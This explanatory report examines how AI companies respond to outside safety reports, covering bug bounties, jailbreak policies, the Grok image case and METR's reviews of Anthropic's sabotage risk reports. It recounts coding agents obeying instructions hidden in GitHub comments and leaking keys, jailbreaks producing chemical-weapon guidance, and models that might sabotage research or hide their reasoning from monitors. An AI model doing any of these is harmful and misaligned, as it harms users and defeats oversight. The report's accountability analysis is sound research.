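# How AI developers respond to external safety reports, and whether independent review improves the responses

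## What a safety report is, and how to judge a reply

Researchers, users, journalists and specialist testing organisations sometimes find that an AI company's model, or the way the company manages it, is unsafe in some way. They send a report to the company, publish it, or both. The company then decides whether the report is right, how serious the problem is, what to change and what to tell the public. Usually nobody else has a say in those decisions, so the company also judges whether its own response was good enough.

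The same concentration of control exists in AI testing generally. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models largely decide what testers assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what reaches the public and how to interpret the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do, and that company self-assessment has a mixed record in other industries. Anyone reading a company's reply therefore needs a way to tell whether it answers the findings or mainly defends what the company had already done.

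### The documents and who writes them

An external safety report is a document in which someone outside an AI company describes a safety problem in the company's models, systems or practices. For example, a researcher might report that a chatbot gave dangerous mental health advice and include the messages that prompted it. The response is whatever the company says or does about the report, and not replying also counts as a response. Some reports come from evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or review companies' safety claims. One evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own.

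Companies write safety documents too. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests and known problems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes one with each release. A risk report is a broader document in which a company argues how much danger its models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Staff draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but observes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

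A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) breaks it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Two narrower claims support it: the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and it could not produce new kinds of attack.

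Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other safety-critical industries followed. Engineers in those industries start the argument when design starts and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly reduced it to a justification written at release, once the model exists.

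### How independent the outsider is

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel place evaluations on a range as part of a larger proposal for handling flaw reports. The range runs from testing by a company's own staff (first-party), to testing by contractors it hires (second-party), to testing by people who have no contract with it (third-party), with grey areas throughout.

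Assessors who are more independent of the company see less of its work. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, as Brundage and colleagues note, and these seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Contractors can see more, but the company sets the terms. The usual difficulties, according to Kalkar and colleagues, are limited access to details of the model, very short deadlines, and engagements that happen only because the developer volunteered or paid for them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. That should let outsiders see more, though Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what these evaluators may publish.

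Independent review requires reviewers who have no stake in the company and are free to disagree with it in public. Reviewers under contract to the company can meet both requirements. In its rules for choosing reviewers of its risk reports, Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with family or romantic ties to its staff. It also says that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. An evaluator could satisfy all these rules and still not be independent if its contract restricts what it can publish.

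The company's reason for bringing in an outsider also matters. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims", add methodological independence and supplement expertise. A reviewer can do all of that honestly, but one invited to confirm a claim starts with a different aim from one invited to disprove it. Barrett and colleagues argue for inviting reviewers to disprove claims.

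### Two different things to review

An outsider can review a company's own safety document or its reply to someone else's report, and a company that does one well may do the other badly. It might publish a careful risk report but ignore a user's well-documented complaint, or publish a thin risk report but fix every reported flaw within a week.

Nearly all the review procedures set up so far examine the company's own document. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer of a risk report will address whether it contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and why, what would reduce the risk further, and whether the redactions (passages the company removes before publication) are reasonable. The list does not include how Anthropic dealt with findings that reached it from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as checking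 a company's safety claims and also measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor could count the handling of outside reports among those practices, but their proposal does not make it a main item.

Most of the AI evidence is about reviews of companies' own documents, so it is only indirect evidence on whether independent review improves replies to external safety reports. The two overlap when a reviewer publishes criticism of a company's risk report, because that criticism is itself an external safety report, which the company has to answer or be seen not to.

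### Why companies defend themselves, often sincerely

A self-justifying reply defends the earlier decision without answering the finding with evidence. People can write one without lying, because of confirmation bias. The standard definition of this bias, from Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief or expectation one already holds. Barrett and colleagues think developers who write their own safety cases are especially exposed to it, because they set out to show that a system is safe rather than to learn whether it is. For instance, staff who expect a model to be a poor hacker may test it on stand-in tasks that are less likely to reveal any hacking skill it has.

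Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* gives the best-known example, the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor because they had fostered a culture of paper safety at the expense of actual safety. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), critics also object that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

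The pressure gets worse once a position is public. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested this in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* by asking 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a nuclear freeze. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. Some expected to justify their positions to another person, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown, while others expected to stay anonymous. Trained scorers rated the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far the writer recognised more than one side of the issue and connected the considerations.

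People who had not yet taken a position and faced an audience of unknown views scored highest, at 2.05, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. They anticipated objections. Among people who had already stated a position, those facing the same audience scored lower than the anonymous group, at 1.39 against 1.64. They concentrated on reasons why they were right and critics were wrong. This narrowing occurred only when people had both committed to a position and had someone to answer to. A company that receives a critical report after releasing a model is in that position. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and the subjects were individuals with opinions on social policy, not companies with products. Still, the finding suggests that it is better to bring in a critic before the company has committed itself.

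Money and loyalty add to this. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting problems. Auditors approved the firm's accounts 29% of the time when told that the firm had hired them, and 21% of the time when told that they worked for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but it came from only a line in a questionnaire.

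Their second experiment put 112 people into groups with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, bargaining over a company that independent experts valued at $14 million. The agents then gave a private valuation and could earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, did so. The agents estimated that their role had shifted their valuations by less than $1 million. Of the agents who hoped for future business from their client, only 17% endorsed its valuation unchanged, but two thirds of the changes they proposed made it more extreme, so criticising the client's valuation did not mean an agent was independent.

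Sincerity is therefore a poor test of a reply. There is also reason to examine paid evaluators closely, because their private judgement may shift along with the client's.

### Disagreement is allowed

Critics still shouldn't be believed automatically, because reports can be wrong and outsiders have their own biases. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this. They want challengers who look for flaws as a prosecutor does, and they expect the opposing biases largely to cancel out. That only works if the company can argue back. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct an auditor's factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions.

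A company can have good grounds for rejecting a finding. The fault may be very rare, which is why Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often a bad output appears. The tester may have used a version that the company has since replaced, or a setting that no customer has. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should cover only the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. A reply that raises one of these objections and supplies the data is disagreement backed by evidence.

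### Five questions for a reply

This report uses the five questions below to compare the cases in later sections. They were written for that purpose and do not come from a regulator or standards body.

1. **Does it answer each finding?** Companies can pick the easiest point and leave the rest. Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic shows the cost. In a fragment of a safety case with seven independent components, all of them necessary, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each, since 0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95. If one unanswered finding cuts a single component to 80%, the whole falls to about 77%.

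2. **Does it give evidence that others can check?** Some evidence has to stay confidential. In that case the company can show it to an outsider who is free to say publicly whether it supports the reply.

3. **Does it concede what is right?** Few careful reports are wrong in every particular, and a reply that grants nothing suggests the narrowing that Tetlock and colleagues measured. If a report really is baseless, this question drops out.

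4. **Does it name an action and a date?** Without both, nobody can later say that the company failed to act.

5. **Has an outsider verified the fix?** The company's announcement of a repair is one more claim by the party under criticism. A verified fix is one that someone outside has checked.

Suppose a researcher sends Larkfield, an invented chatbot company, a report with three findings. First, in conversations longer than fifty messages, the chatbot gave advice that breaks Larkfield's self-harm policy in 46 of 200 tests. Second, Larkfield's system card describes only tests on short conversations. Third, the researcher says an update in March caused the fault.

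In one version of events, Larkfield denies the problem. It says that safety is its highest priority, that the model passed extensive tests before release, and that the researcher's conversations do not reflect normal use. Those tests are the short ones the researcher had just called inadequate. The claim about normal use could have been a real objection if Larkfield had published the share of conversations that run past fifty messages.

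In another version, Larkfield thanks the researcher, accepts that long conversations are difficult and promises that stronger protections are on the way. This reply defends nothing, so it is not self-justifying. It may be the best that anyone could honestly offer in the first week, but it is not enough by the third month.

In the last version, Larkfield documents a repair. It repeats the test, gets a similar failure rate and publishes the result. It admits the gap in the system card and commits to including long conversations in the next one. It rejects the claim about the March update, because the older version fails 44 times in 200, and releases those results too. It promises a fix by 30 June, delivers it on time, and gives the researcher access to test again.

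| Question | Denial | Promise | Documented repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finding answered? | None | One, vaguely | All three |
| Checkable evidence? | None | None | Results for both versions |
| Concedes what is right? | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, on two findings |
| Action and date? | Neither | Action, no date | Both |
| Fix verified by an outsider? | No fix | No fix yet | Yes, by the researcher |

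The documented repair is the best reply, although it is the only one in which Larkfield gives evidence that one of the researcher's findings is wrong. It is weakest in the last row. Larkfield could have trained the model on little more than the original 200 conversations, which would let it pass a rerun of them, so the researcher writes 200 new ones and finds five failures. That result applies only to the repaired version, and the next update to the model could change it.

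## Uninvited reports of flaws and harms

Larkfield's researcher got a reply, a deadline and a chance to test the repair, but most people who report real problems have no contract with the company and little claim on its time. Some never used the system that harmed them. Laws such as the EU AI Act are beginning to require companies to notify regulators of some incidents, but they do not guarantee a reply to the person who complained.

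### Public replies after harm

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. Its founder took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records help the industry avoid repeating failures. News stories seldom contain enough technical detail for that, so in 2023 the editors began tagging reports that contained a response from whoever had allegedly built or run the system. The response had to be public and official, and it had to at least acknowledge the incident directly and without prompting.

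For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who had built the system, who had run it and who had been harmed. Editors had tagged 163 reports, or 3.4% of the total, as responses. These came from 48 incidents, and the researchers read all 638 reports attached to those incidents. Only five of the tagged reports met the definition of an official statement that the company had volunteered.

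Many of the rest recorded what other people did. When fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the tagged responses were about the actions of parents, police and legislators. Others were quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained from the company, often blaming someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles under invented AI authors, said its supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors than advertised, said its customers could adjust the model. Both statements may have been true, but neither addressed the company's own part in the failure.

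The five official replies included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of release, and Google's statement about its Gemini model drawing racially diverse Nazis. The companies could not easily have denied the problem in any of these cases. They said they would learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the replies about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

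Clear responsibility did not seem to make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. The evidence is weak, because the difference is between 16 incidents and the roughly 22 that would have been proportionate.

The database also misses a lot because it depends on news coverage, almost all of it in English, and a few people submit a large share of the reports. It would not normally record a private apology, a refund or an unannounced repair. The editors started tagging replies late, so some replies to older incidents may be missing. The five replies are therefore poor evidence of how often companies answer complaints, but better evidence that companies rarely volunteer a public explanation, even for failures that reach the news.

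### Where a flaw report goes

Someone who finds a flaw must first find out where to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for a reporting channel at 264 AI companies, checking the standard file in which websites list security contacts, the main bug-reporting platforms, and the companies' own sites. They found no channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying.

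Large developers may have several reporting channels, which causes confusion. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, government agencies and incident databases, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told the team they need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, since one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other firms' products. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details.

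Once a report arrives, the company decides whether it falls within the programme's scope and how serious it is. OpenAI's own bounty teams sort the submissions and may pass them between the safety and security programmes (OpenAI, 2026). In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers often grade severity by unpublished criteria, and that one developer can give a finding its top rating while another treats it as minor. Both file such reports themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They write that, even with those contacts, companies dispute the severity, set the timetable alone and do not promise to act.

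Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mention AI commit the company to a response time, compared with 31% of other policies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, about a technique that defeated Grok's safeguards across many subjects. He sent redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon to the address that xAI's bounty programme gives for model problems. He received only an automated reply. This is one reporter's account, but it is specific enough for xAI to rebut if it is wrong.

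Reporters may also have to keep their findings secret. Anthropic forbids participants in its bounty for dangerous-weapons content to disclose even repaired flaws without its consent, and OpenAI's equivalent puts all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). A flaw in one model often exists in others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a reporter could need a day or more to fill in the forms to notify a dozen organisations.

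### Why jailbreaks fare worse

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a story. A prompt injection attacks someone else's AI system through instructions hidden in text the system reads. Piao and colleagues found 48 companies whose reporting policies mentioned AI flaws, and counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

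| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

The flaws at the top resemble security bugs. They hurt someone other than the attacker, an engineer can usually reproduce them, and there is something specific to fix. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why its bug bounty left out jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two are duplicates when the programme pays only the first finder, and a model may have infinitely many. Google also excluded them from the new AI bounty it announced in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in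 New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported, but still encouraged researchers to report them by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's products, but got no acknowledgement and found no place to describe the method rather than a single bad answer.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for a chatbot tricked into swearing, but not for one tricked into explaining how to make a chemical weapon, because the victims would be other people. The companies partly accept this. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March 2026, but its private programme pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of dangerous biology questions. Researchers can take part only if OpenAI admits them and they sign an NDA.

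Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. It accepts reports from anyone without requiring an NDA, lets them publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and lets them tell other developers. It does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model over such a jailbreak within days of its launch. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Anthropic's weapons reporting programme remaining closed after facing no comparable intervention.

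### The companies' difficulties

Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its bounty. About one in six led a product team to change something, which was similar to the rate across its other bounties. Many reports were hard to confirm because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Google's staff could not always tell whether a report was mistaken or described something that happens once in a hundred attempts.

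Rare failures are hard to reproduce. If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, someone who tries the prompt 100 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it, and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. OpenAI's public bounty requires attacks that hijack another user's agent to work at least half the time, and a flaw that common will almost always appear within five attempts. The rule saves a great deal of staff time, but it also excludes rarer failures that matter at scale, since a 1% failure rate over a million requests means 10,000 failures.

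The volume of reports has made all this worse. Submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Companies have responded differently. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Microsoft paid out a record $20 million in a year, while Apple capped the number of bugs one researcher can file.

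These are good reasons for slow replies, strict forms and some automated rejections, but weaker reasons for giving people no way to report a whole class of flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute the claim that jailbreaks need long-term research before anyone can fix them, because some defences can block a whole family of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

### "Working as intended"

Seven companies in Piao and colleagues' sample excluded some AI flaws on the grounds that the model was behaving as expected. Anthropic gave a similar reply about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard it created for connecting AI models to outside tools. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes how software built on Anthropic's MCP code can pass a stranger's input straight into a command that the computer runs. OX asked Anthropic to restrict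 which commands the code would accept. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", as Tom's Hardware also reported. OX says Anthropic's position was that the default is secure and that developers who build on the protocol must screen the input.

OX sells protection against this kind of flaw, and the figures in its title are its own. Anthropic's reply has some basis, since a component that exists to start programs will inevitably start them. But OX also listed ten flaws in products built on the protocol, with only three marked as patched, which suggests that many developers were not doing the screening. Calling the behavior "expected" means that the code matches its design, but OX's complaint was about the design. Answering it would require evidence that developers can be relied on to use the design safely.

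In a case from April 2026, three companies responded differently to the same finding. The security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University hid instructions in comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site. AI coding agents that read the comments followed the instructions and leaked passwords and access keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the finding. Anthropic rated it critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools its agent had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation.

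Guan argues that Anthropic's and Google's repairs leave the cause in place, because the agents still read strangers' text while they have access to powerful tools. He did not try a full bypass of Anthropic's repair, so that part of his argument is untested. GitHub's reply is franker about the cause, but a company that already knew of the limitation also has to explain what it had told its customers.

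### Grok and images of real people

In late 2025, users of the social network X found that xAI's Grok, which is built into the site, would edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

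One of the earliest replies was generated by Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints* (Parkin, 2026) quoted its output, which said it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. A chatbot can generate an apology whether or not anyone at the company has looked into the problem, so this is not evidence of what xAI knew or was doing.

X's own reply focused on users. At the start of January its Safety account posted a statement about people who prompted Grok, and X was still referring the BBC to that statement on 12 January (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). X also said that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images*). The reply may have described X's moderation accurately, but it did not explain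 why Grok had made the images when people asked.

Regulators were already asking that question. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). X's answer did not satisfy Ofcom, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. On 12 January the regulator opened a formal investigation that could end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, dismissed British moves to ban the service as "any excuse for censorship".

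On 14 January the prime minister told Parliament he had heard that X was acting to comply with British law. Late that day xAI announced restrictions on all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). They were meant to stop Grok editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, but Crowell & Moring notes that they applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". By the next morning, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), there were reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear. The changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not its assistant on X.

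Ofcom welcomed the measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. On 3 February it set out its next steps and the limits of the Online Safety Act as it applies to AI chatbots.

X introduced the restrictions nine days after Ofcom first wrote to it and two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation. Other governments and the press were also pressuring X in the same two weeks, so the dates cannot establish whose pressure led it to act. They do show that X had a technical remedy available while it was still blaming users. On the five questions, X eventually acted on a known date, but it did not publicly explain the cause, and the first outside checks suggested that the fix was incomplete.

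### Proposed remedies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarise, makes the most developed proposals. One is a standard form on which reporters record which system they used, when they used it, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it breaks and how often it occurs. The form would ease the trouble Google describes and make it harder for developers to defend rejecting a report without explanation.

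Legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. Terms of service often prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, so researchers can break a contract by testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says safe harbour should also protect them from account bans. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but only 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such a clause may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak, because the same policies often exclude jailbreaks.

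The paper's most ambitious proposal is a clearing house called a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to every affected company and set the date they become public. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began coordinating repairs between researchers and vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the AI clearing house to grade each report against a common standard and publish how long each developer takes to fix its flaws. This would bring independent review into the handling of reports. They want participating developers to fund the rewards, which could recreate some of the financial dependence that weakens paid evaluators. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

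Some of the people behind the paper have since built FLARE-AI, a free tool that covers part of this. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs them to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise they complete six required fields, or up to 30 with the optional ones. The tool then produces a machine-readable file, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases should get it.

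Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in developing a tool for reporting AI flaws. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. The tool went public on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers leave to future research whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

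FLARE-AI keeps no central record of reports, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but also means the tool cannot show whether a company answered. Barton-Cooper had already sent his report on Grok to the address xAI specified, so better delivery alone would not have got him a reply.

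## METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports left a much fuller record than Barton-Cooper's report on Grok, which went unanswered. Three times between August 2025 and May 2026, METR listed its objections to an Anthropic document, Anthropic responded, and METR published the objections that remained. These exchanges are the closest thing in AI to a before-and-after measurement of what an outside reviewer changes. METR's objections count here as external safety reports, and Anthropic's revisions as its response.

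### What Anthropic argued

Sabotage here means that an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. A model might do safety research badly on purpose, plant flaws in code, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or distort a government's decisions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not fully negligible. They examined nine ways a model could commit such sabotage, listing the obstacles to each and estimating their strength. Their whole argument relied on three general claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

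Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so its unreliability was less reassuring. Anthropic argued instead that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests had found no sign of such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It added that the model's limits would make an ambitious plan very hard to carry out under the company's monitoring. This argument depends heavily on the tests working, and most of METR's serious objections were about the tests.

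### How the pilot review worked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an official review that began on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, its proposed redactions for the public version, and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team. The two organisations discussed these in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

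METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that METR was relying on but could not check from outside. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR had received everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how capable the model was. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

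To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, since any discrepancy would mean that either the company or the employee was mistaken. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

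METR also asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's automated monitors, a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle. Anthropic responded on all five points, but METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

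The report and METR's review both went through several revisions. The final review covers the version of the report METR received on 26 October, two days before publication. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and made no changes.

### The checklist answer that Anthropic corrected

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's staff and automated monitors read some of that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and the company counted the lack of such signs as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how candid the reasoning is. If training punished the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model might have learned to leave them out and act on them anyway. One item on the checklist was therefore for Anthropic to confirm that training had not punished the model in this way.

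Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised several sections of its report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It said that internal miscommunications had become clear only because of METR's questions, and that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. It also explained in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with the problem across three models.

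Anthropic responded to the finding, admitted the error and changed both the document and its practice. The response is weakest on outside verification, because only Anthropic investigated how much pressure there had been. METR still had a significant objection, that the model could have learned to keep bad goals out of its reasoning, and thought the newly disclosed pressure made this more plausible.

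This is the best evidence in the three reviews that METR's involvement mattered. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its first answer was wrong. Its internal stress-testing team had already drafted a review of the same report, but by Anthropic's account the confusion surfaced only when METR asked. METR's question was narrow and factual, and someone at the company had to check the answer. A request for comments on the general argument might well have left the error undiscovered.

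### What the counts show

METR grades its objections by how much they matter to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about one of the claims, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it, and METR has never recorded one in these reviews.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains the February 2026 objections and covers the version of the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic shared on 11 February. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, which METR reviewed in a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR published both reviews, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

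| Report under review | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after | Had Anthropic already published it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | No |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Yes |
| Automated R&D section (May 2026) | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Yes |

The number of METR's objections fell from 23 to 12 in the pilot, from 23 to 15 in the Opus 4.6 review, and from 9 to 7 in the May review. METR dropped more than 11 objections in the pilot, because some of the final 12 were new. METR also dropped some objections without Anthropic changing its report, because the company settled them in conversation or in writing. The May decrease is even weaker evidence of changes to the report, because METR removed those two objections in anticipation of edits by Anthropic.

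Only the Opus 4.6 review has enough detail to examine the changes closely, because METR listed every objection it withdrew. The list has two significant issues, six minor ones, and a ninth that Anthropic had settled privately before addressing it in the report. It doesn't include Anthropic's new wording, so the sorting here is based on what METR asked for in each objection.

Four of the nine were mainly requests for clearer wording. In the most important, METR asked Anthropic to state what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably as a claim that a test could disprove. Two others were about claims Anthropic had made without giving reasons. In the last, METR asked Anthropic to separate two claims it had combined: that staff would notice if a harmful plan spread among copies of the model, and that an unnoticed spread would not be catastrophic.

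In another four objections, METR asked Anthropic to change or narrow a claim. Anthropic's report had treated reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, as the main potential source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that earlier stages of training could produce them too. The other three objections were minor: Anthropic had applied reasoning about its own offices to outside users, had compared Claude's opportunities to those of a single employee, and had been too quick to say that the model never tried to disguise what it was doing.

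Only one of the nine involved new evidence, which Anthropic already had. The company had left out the model's score on one test because it doubted the result. It told METR privately that the score was low, then added information to the revised report.

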